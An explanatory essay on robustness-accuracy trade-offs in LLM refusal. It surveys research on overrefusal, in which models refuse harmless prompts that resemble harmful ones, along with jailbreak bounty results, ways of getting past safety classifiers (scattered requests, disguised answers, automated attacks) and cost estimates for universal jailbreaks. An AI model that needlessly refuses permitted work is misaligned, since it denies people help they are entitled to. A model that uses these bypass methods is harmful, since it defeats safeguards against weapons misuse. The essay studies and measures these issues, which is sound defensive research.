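*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the loss of accuracy is much larger. One feature matches the correct class 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it much. Many other features each carry a very weak signal, but their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, a signal of 0.03 in each is enough. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 reverses the signal, so they look exactly as they would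 for the other class.

Any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under this attack. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of ordinary inputs, and the weak ones are nearly always right. To be wrong only 1% of the time, the classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack creates the same contradiction in 95% of inputs, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness here lowers ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points.

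In Nakkiran's similar problem, rounding each feature removed the attack without reducing accuracy. Rounding doesn't help here because the altered features have the same distribution as genuine features of the other class, so even a more sophisticated classifier couldn't tell the two apart.

For refusal, the strong feature might be the help the user requests, and the weak ones the many cues in the prompt's tone and vocabulary. Attackers can change these cues freely, so a model that ignored them would be harder to fool, but it would also misjudge more ordinary prompts.

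How much overrefusal matters also depends on how common harmful prompts are. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that, for classes with bell-curve distributions, the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy grows when one class is much more common than the other. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the model with 8.8% overrefusal wrongly refuses about 88 prompts for each harmful one it stops. Without the attack, it would wrongly refuse about nine for each.

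### When the classes are far apart

The cost disappears if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call two classes r-separated if every example of one is at least 2r away from every example of the other. For such classes, they define the score

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

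For a positive example, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most one unit, so f has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1/r. The guarantee |f(x)|/L then gives a margin of at least r. The same argument works for negative examples, so the classifier makes no errors on either class, even if an attacker moves the input by less than r.

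Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image datasets, using the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance between two images. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, compared with a typical attack size of 0.031. In MNIST, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. Classes in the other two datasets were also separated by more than twice the attack size, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

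The classes in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed aren't separated, because the bell curves overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The two results are therefore compatible, and the two groups disagree only about which kind of data real tasks resemble. On these image datasets, the evidence favors Yang and colleagues.

Yet robust image networks do lose accuracy, which Yang and colleagues attribute to training. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones. Without attacks, it correctly classified 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of new ones, while a normally trained network correctly classified 93.8% of new ones. The adversarially trained network had learned a robust boundary for its training images that did not generalize well to new ones.

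They then added dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, dropout raised a TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, at least part of the original loss of accuracy was avoidable. Smoother networks were generally more robust in these experiments, but past a certain point, extra smoothness sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy.

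Other work also points to training. Bhagoji and colleagues found that robust networks had error rates well above the lowest achievable, especially on CIFAR-10 and against larger attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

### When a boundary ignores real differences

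Classes may be closer together than they appear in a dataset, because a dataset leaves out most of the inputs that people could classify. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, less than half the separation that Yang and colleagues measured. People read 26% of the manually altered images as a different digit, and 88% when the changes were as large as 0.4.

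A classifier that gives the same answer throughout a region where the correct answer changes will miss those changes. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They tested a network certified to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On images altered within that limit, the network agreed with human labelers 60% of the time when a program chose the changes and 12% when a person did. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the original answer even for images whose correct answer had changed.

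The problem arises whenever the distance used in training places some inputs of another class closer to an example than some inputs of its own class. Any protected region around the example that is large enough to include every attack then also includes inputs that deserve a different answer. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification problem, because anyone who had such a distance could classify an input by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

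In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off in text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They made the models more robust by randomly replacing words with synonyms during training. To test for excessive invariance, they replaced one word with its antonym, which usually changes the correct answer, and counted how often the models kept their original answers.

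| Training of BERT | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms pulled closer, antonyms pushed away | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training with random synonym replacement made BERT less sensitive to harmless changes of wording, but also less sensitive to changes of meaning. Accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the lost sensitivity to meaning. The method in the last row pulls the model's representation of a sentence toward that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. It resisted both attacks better than ordinary training did, but kept less than half of the protection against synonyms that random replacement had provided. RoBERTa showed the same pattern.

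### Whether requests are well separated

A model should answer "How do I get into my email account?" and, under many policies, refuse "How do I get into her email account?" The two requests differ by one word, but a paraphrase of the second could replace every word and keep the same purpose.

A harmful request and a harmless one can differ by a single word, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust to every one-word replacement. A certificate that the model will refuse the harmful request after any such replacement would also require it to refuse the harmless one. Some of the certified robustness described earlier would therefore be overrefusal. Certifying only against synonym replacements avoids this conflict but leaves out most of the rewordings that jailbreakers use.

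Distance could instead count only rewordings that keep a request's purpose. An attacker's rewordings of the second request then never turn it into the first, and the two classes are separate unless the same text can serve both purposes. This is the right definition for refusal, but it requires knowing the purpose of every text, which is what the classifier has to determine.

How far apart two requests are in activation space depends on what the model has learned and on the layer. The two email requests can be far apart at a layer that represents whose account it is. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026), Chen, Hao and colleagues plotted the last-token activations of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. In Llama 2 7B, the two groups were distinct at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more and more in deeper layers. If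 the plots are accurate, the model has information that would separate the groups but uses it poorly in later layers. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the full space, so the overlap in deeper layers is less certain than the separation at layer 13.

### What overrefusal benchmarks measure

Researchers usually measure overrefusal with harmless prompts that look harmful, like the 250 in XSTest. OR-Bench uses language models to generate such prompts in much larger numbers. Because these prompts are difficult cases, models refuse them much more often than they refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

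When they built the MORBench benchmark, Pan and colleagues found that the choice of prompts can change the result tenfold. Their selection method, RASS, starts with harmful prompts in seven languages and has a model rewrite each one into harmless prompts that still sound harmful. It then finds rewritten prompts that several models refuse. Subtracting the average activation of the harmful prompts from the average activation of these refused prompts gives a direction v. RASS scores each new candidate by the cosine between h − s and v, where h is the candidate's activation and s is the activation of the harmful prompt it came from, both projected onto a few main directions. After a filter removes prompts that are still harmful, the 100 highest-scoring candidates for each language and category make up the benchmark's 8,400 prompts.

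| Model | Refused, before selection | Refused, MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |

On English prompts, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B looked about equally cautious before selection, but on MORBench the Llama model refused seven times as many prompts.

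Pan and colleagues explain this by the prompts' position in the model's activation space. In two-dimensional plots of last-layer activations, prompts that trigger overrefusal often fell near the border between the harmful and harmless groups, and so did the prompts that RASS selected. This fits the idea that most overrefusal happens close to the boundary. But RASS scores prompts by how well they align with a direction, not by their distance from the boundary, and it takes that direction from prompts that models already refuse. A high refusal rate on MORBench therefore partly reflects how RASS chose the prompts.

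Llama 2 7B refused 1% of the Italian prompts, 8% of the French and 16% of the Japanese. Pan and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign of uneven safety boundaries. Low overrefusal in a language doesn't necessarily mean the boundary is accurate there, because the model may also refuse fewer harmful prompts in that language. Other models answered far more harmful prompts in some languages than in English.

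Prompts near the boundary should be especially useful for training, and Pan and colleagues found a small effect in that direction. Preference training on randomly chosen prompts lowered a Llama 2 model's refusal rate on MORBench from 32.6% to 32.3%, while training on RASS prompts lowered it to 31.8%. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 25.4% to 24.7% with random prompts and to 23.9% with RASS prompts. Pan and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, so even these small gains could have come from the models becoming slightly more permissive in general.

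### Why training on harmful prompts spreads refusal

Chen, Hao and colleagues asked why training makes models refuse harmless prompts even when the training labels are correct. They define the refusal preference margin of a harmless prompt x as

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

Here p is the probability of one particular refusal or one particular helpful answer. If m = 2, the model is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to write that refusal as that answer.

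Let g_r be the gradient of the training loss for refusing x, and g_h the gradient of the loss for answering it helpfully. One training step on harmful prompts, with average gradient ḡ and learning rate η, changes the margin by approximately

η(g_r − g_h)·ḡ.

A training step on harmful prompts pushes x toward refusal if learning to refuse those prompts resembles learning to refuse x more than learning to answer x. The paper's proposition splits the gradient product that measures this difference into a part inside the main directions of the harmful gradients and a part outside them. If the inside part is positive and larger than the outside part, the margin increases for a small enough learning rate.

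This follows from the definition of a gradient, so the evidence is in the measurements. In Llama 2 7B, gradients from different harmful prompts were very similar and lay mostly in a few directions. They were also more similar to g_r than to g_h for the harmless prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues point out that refusals are highly repetitive, which Labunets had proposed as the reason refusal depends on so few directions. This repetition may therefore make refusal both easier to erase and more likely to spread to harmless prompts.

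Their training method, GOAL, removes the part of the gradient that lies in the ten main harmful directions when the model trains on a helpful answer to a harmless prompt that looks harmful. It also pushes apart the last-layer activations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. They trained three models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. The table compares GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on data built the same way.

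| Model and training | XSTest, answered | OR-Bench-Hard, answered | JailbreakBench, safe | Other harmful prompts, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, original | 69.8% | 62.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 80.9% | 58.1% | 96% | 97.7% |
| GOAL | 92.0% | 70.1% | 97% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 80.0% | 26.5% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 89.8% | 66.0% | 96% | 97.9% |
| GOAL | 95.1% | 77.0% | 96% | 98.6% |
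| Llama 2 13B, original | 75.1% | 20.0% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 89.8% | 59.0% | 97% | 99.8% |
| GOAL | 92.9% | 73.0% | 97% | 99.8% |

All three models answered many more harmless prompts after GOAL. Their safety scores changed by about one point at most, except for Gemma's score on JailbreakBench, which rose by seven. Much of the original models' overrefusal was therefore avoidable. For the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the examples mattered more than the new method. The safety scores come from fixed benchmarks, so they don't measure how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

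The two parts of GOAL worked better together than separately. On OR-Bench-Hard, Llama 2 7B answered 72.0% of the prompts with only the gradient change, 69.0% with only the separation of activations and 77.0% with both. But the gradient change leaves the harmful gradients as they are, so it doesn't remove the pull described in the proposition. The results are therefore stronger evidence that GOAL works than evidence of why it works.

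The choice of layers also mattered. Training only layers 12 to 22 of Llama 2 7B did as well on OR-Bench-Hard as training all 32. Training only the earlier layers gave 61.9%, and training only the later ones gave 56.0%. This fits the plots that show the two groups still distinct at layer 13, since training the middle layers can take effect before the distinction fades.

### Training on pairs from both sides

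In *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues studied a boundary within a single topic. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3 8B on its own responses, a form of self-distillation.

Training only on refusals raised the model's refusal rate on manipulative prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe responses on three broader tests, one of them built around jailbreaks, fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, which measuring only unsafe responses would have missed.

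Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers reduced overrefusal. When other models wrote the answers, the overrefusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% in one setup and 25.2% in another. When Qwen3 wrote its own answers and a classifier checked them, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%, but unsafe responses rose modestly. Both the author of the answers and the checking changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

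In the most informative experiment, a generator wrote a pair of requests for each harmful prompt, one a harmful paraphrase and the other a harmless request on the same subject. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. The model refused 4.2% of the harmless requests, down from 32.9%, and 87.7% of the harmful ones, down from 91.9%. That is about 443 fewer wrong refusals and 64 more missed harmful prompts.

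The paired examples seem to have improved the model's ability to tell the two groups apart, rather than only making it more permissive. Under the bell-curve model, the original rates correspond to a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations between the groups, and the new rates to a gap of about 2.9. If the developers had only moved the threshold until overrefusal reached 4.2%, correct refusal would have fallen to about 54% under the same model. The evidence comes from one topic and mainly one model, and the 1,539 pairs were not jailbreaks.

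### Attack success and overrefusal together

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) measured both overrefusal and resistance to jailbreak prompts from S-Eval and SALAD-Bench. Its dataset, LIS, has only 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts chosen to cover many kinds of risk. The other half are harmless prompts that a model rewrote until a safety classifier flagged them but a stronger judge still rated them harmless. The paper compared LIS with TRIDENT-Edge, which has 19,000 examples and no harmless look-alikes, and WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples, including some harmless look-alikes. In the table, overrefusal is the average over five benchmarks.

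| Model and training data | S-Eval jailbreaks, unsafe | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, unsafe | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Edge | 7.3% | 1.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1, WildJailbreak | 23.3% | 14.9% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1, LIS | 12.5% | 3.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, TRIDENT-Edge | 8.8% | 2.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, WildJailbreak | 24.8% | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LIS | 26.2% | 8.0% | 15.9% |

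LIS led to less overrefusal than TRIDENT-Edge but more successful jailbreaks, which may mostly reflect a different balance between the two. It did better than WildJailbreak on all three measures for Llama and on two of three for Qwen, with less than a hundredth of the data. So a developer's choice of training examples can change the trade-off itself, as well as the balance a model strikes within it.

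The ranking depends on which overrefusal test is used, though. The Llama model trained on WildJailbreak refused 6.4% of XSTest and 48.7% of FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With LIS, the figures were 34.8% and 10.5%. Li and colleagues based their rewriting procedure on the one used for FalseReject, which may explain the difference, since a model can learn to recognize one style of harmless prompt without learning to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones in general.

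Models that reason before answering can also become too cautious if their instructions cover only safety. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *STAR-S* that prompting a model to reason only about safety rules greatly increased overrefusal, so they added general rules about being helpful.

### Overlap or poor training

Some overrefusal would remain even with perfect training. If a curious student and an arsonist type the same question, nothing in the text distinguishes them, and the developer has to choose between wrongly refusing the student and helping the arsonist. Information about the user can reduce these errors, and so can a partial answer that helps the student more than the arsonist. For requests people disagree about, such as those for copyrighted text, there is no settled correct response until the developer's policy sets one.

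Attackers make the overlap larger because harmless prompts must be compared with everything an attacker can turn a harmful prompt into. If an attacker can disguise a request as a question that many innocent people ask, refusing it means refusing them too. Excessive invariance causes similar errors, but these are avoidable. A developer who requires the same decision after every small edit will get wrong decisions on requests like the two about email accounts. Requiring it only for rewordings that keep the purpose avoids those errors.

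Training is to blame for overrefusal when a different method reduces it by much more than it weakens protection against harmful requests. By this test, training caused most of the overrefusal in the paired political prompts and much of the overrefusal that GOAL removed. It also caused much of the overrefusal seen with circuit breakers, because X-Boundary produced far less with only slightly weaker protection against multi-turn attacks. ParaGuard supports the same explanation, since a model that answers one wording of a harmless request and refuses another isn't responding to a difference in harm. The evidence is strongest for plain prompts and much weaker for attackers who adapt to the new boundary, because few of these studies tested such attackers.

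Nobody has measured how much overlap remains. Researchers could estimate it by taking the prompts that a well-trained model gets wrong, including successful jailbreaks, and asking careful readers to apply the same policy to the text alone. The mistakes that the readers also make would roughly measure the overlap. Better training could in principle remove most of the others.

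## Evidence from deployed safeguards

Several companies pair their chat models with separate classifiers that can block a conversation. A jailbreak then succeeds only if it falls on the allowed side of both the model's own refusal boundary and the classifier's.

The nearest jailbreak is therefore at least as far away as the farther of the two boundaries, and it may be much farther. Suppose both boundaries are flat and a harmful prompt lies at a distance of 3 from each. If the shortest routes to them point the same way, the nearest jailbreak is also 3 away. If the routes are at right angles, it is about 4.2 away. If they partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.8, it is about 9.5 away. The routes could oppose each other if the disguises that get a prompt past the classifier also make the model more likely to refuse.

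### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Training starts with a constitution, a list of rules that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring controlled chemicals is restricted. A model with no refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. The team paraphrases and translates these, puts them into known jailbreak formats and uses a language model to generate more attacks. It then fine-tunes language models on this data to tell harmful text from harmless text. The constitution is in effect a written harm boundary, and the training data cover both sides of it.

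One classifier checks the prompt. A second checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Refusal training often acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, but the second classifier keeps checking until the response ends.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, to try to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. The participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours and filed 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more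 than six questions, and none contained answers to all ten.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a product. A later version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to below 5%, but the prompts were a fixed set, and no human red-teamers attacked this version in the study. The evidence of robustness against people who adapt therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with low overrefusal.

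### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that the classifiers were vulnerable to attacks that scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking text, and to attacks that disguised the answer so that it meant little to a classifier that couldn't read the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such disguises also made the model less accurate. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

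The team responded with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt, then looked for ways to run it with less compute. The final version starts with a linear probe, a classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also checks the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

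In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
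| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly uses less compute than the first, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the two were equally vulnerable, a result this favorable to the last one would still happen about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured 0.073% for the older design, so most of that improvement came before the new methods.

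In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no participant found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Participants found none for the third system in the table either. However, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that system with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty can miss attacks that better-equipped people would find.

In the two-stage design, an exchange that gets past the probe never reaches the second classifier. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one stage, and the distance to a bypass is the smaller of the distances to the two stages' decision boundaries. Cunningham and colleagues compensate by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 100 times the share that the system refuses.

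The probe and the language-model classifier complement each other well. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, their harmfulness rankings agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The two-boundary example predicts this when the shortest routes point in different directions, but nobody measured the routes.

### Four models under the same attacks

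In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The group combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were generated at random and 500 were chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

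Testing found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 500 expert-chosen attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The conditions were nearly identical, except that Fable 5 and Sol ran at a lower reasoning level in the first round, which should have made them easier to jailbreak.

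The models' results were much more alike without jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses was harmful. Gemini and Sol each answered one of the 360 requests, although their resistance to jailbreaks was very different. Fable 5 answered none, and Grok answered 15. When asked to label the plain requests, each of the four systems either labeled as harmful or blocked at least 359 of them, so a failure to recognize harmful requests doesn't explain the difference in resistance either.

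### What an attacker's cost measures

Timm and colleagues also expressed robustness as the amount spent on random attacks per universal jailbreak found, which was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of July 29, gives $24 for Grok's weakest domain.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of those found may be variations on the same idea. A second estimate, the expected cost of finding the first one, is roughly

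price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for near-duplicates. The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and tests it on about 100 only if it works on at least half of them. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology, where neither model had one. The announcement's claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore depends on which measure is used, but the ranking doesn't.

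A margin measures the distance to the nearest jailbreak, but the cost of finding one depends on how common jailbreaks are among the candidates an attacker tries. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and each candidate takes 20 attempts. The expected cost is then $8 if one candidate in 20 works and $800 if one in 2,000 works, even though the nearest jailbreak could be equally close in both cases.

Cost also covers the whole system, including any filters, and is measured for attacks that work on many requests, whereas a margin describes one prompt and one boundary. But cost can change when the boundary doesn't, since halving a provider's prices also halves the attacker's cost. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

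For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI reports only a lower bound of about $14,200. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would probably need to try more than 300 on average. The bound therefore depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as how strong the safeguards are. It also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which have broken many defenses that withstood fixed attacks.

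### The Fable 5 jailbreak and its aftermath

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

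Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code. The company has an interest in this conclusion, though it says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards judged both extremely strong.

The company's explanation relies on what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. This margin is like the lowered threshold in the bell-curve example, not a measured distance. A jailbreak that lowers scores only a little therefore unblocks requests in the band but not the most harmful ones. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

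A new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for these false alarms. The 99% figure covers a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier resists others.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier cut these redirects by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

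Anthropic says the new biology classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones and still generally catches the risky ones. The company doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the change, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better-shaped boundary and how much from a more permissive one.

A low refusal rate across all traffic can be misleading when the refusals are concentrated in one subject, such as biology. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all the refused requests are about a subject that makes up 1% of traffic, it refuses 5% of the requests on that subject.

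### Attacker effort and monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long experts need to break a system's safeguards. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. These are single measurements of particular experts, so the 40-fold difference is only a rough guide.

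The effort needed for a jailbreak varies as much within a model as between models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

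Automation can reduce the human effort needed to bypass safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the system, with only one fully successful attack. The institute concluded that defenses that examine one interaction at a time are poorly suited to stopping the automated attack, and recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

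Monitoring and account bans can make a jailbreak harder to find without moving any decision boundary. If a search needs 10,000 blocked attempts and the provider closes each account after 10, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts. This protection disappears once someone has a jailbreak that works on the first try, unless the provider also detects and blocks that jailbreak.

Hiding the boundary can also slow a search, because the attacker no longer learns which attempts crossed it. Anthropic first made one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered AI development, invisible to users. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, while invisible ones can target requests more narrowly and cause few false alarms. Anthropic later said hiding the safeguard was the wrong trade-off and made it visible.

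### Boundary geometry or layering

None of these tests measured a margin, a Lipschitz constant or curvature, so they provide little direct evidence about geometry. The most useful evidence comes from comparing domains within the same model. The table shows the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak and the share of plain requests that each provider blocked before the model generated anything. The shares are averages over FAR.AI's two sets of requests.

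| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

Biology is the only domain where Grok and Gemini had no universal jailbreaks, and the only one where their providers blocked most requests before generation. Each model has the same size and number of dimensions in every domain, so neither property can explain the difference by itself. An extra filter for biology can explain it, though the developers may also have trained the models more heavily to refuse biology requests.

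Blocking requests before generation can't fully explain why Sol held up better than Grok. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was the easiest domain in which to break Grok. OpenAI's system blocked only about 1% of them, and FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for Sol. OpenAI may have stopped those attacks by checking the output, or Sol's own refusal boundary may be better. FAR.AI tested complete systems, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

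Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming program. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%, adding the prompt classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had already softened many requests to get past the classifiers. For these prompts, the classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than the model's own refusal boundary did.

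But each added classifier has its own boundary, which is plausibly harder to cross because the classifier's scope is narrow. A classifier for one kind of weapon has to learn a much smaller harm boundary than a general chatbot does, and its developer can block a wide band of doubtful requests without affecting most users. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to defend against, as the bell-curve model predicts when the gap between the two classes is large. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so a wider band blocks more legitimate work.
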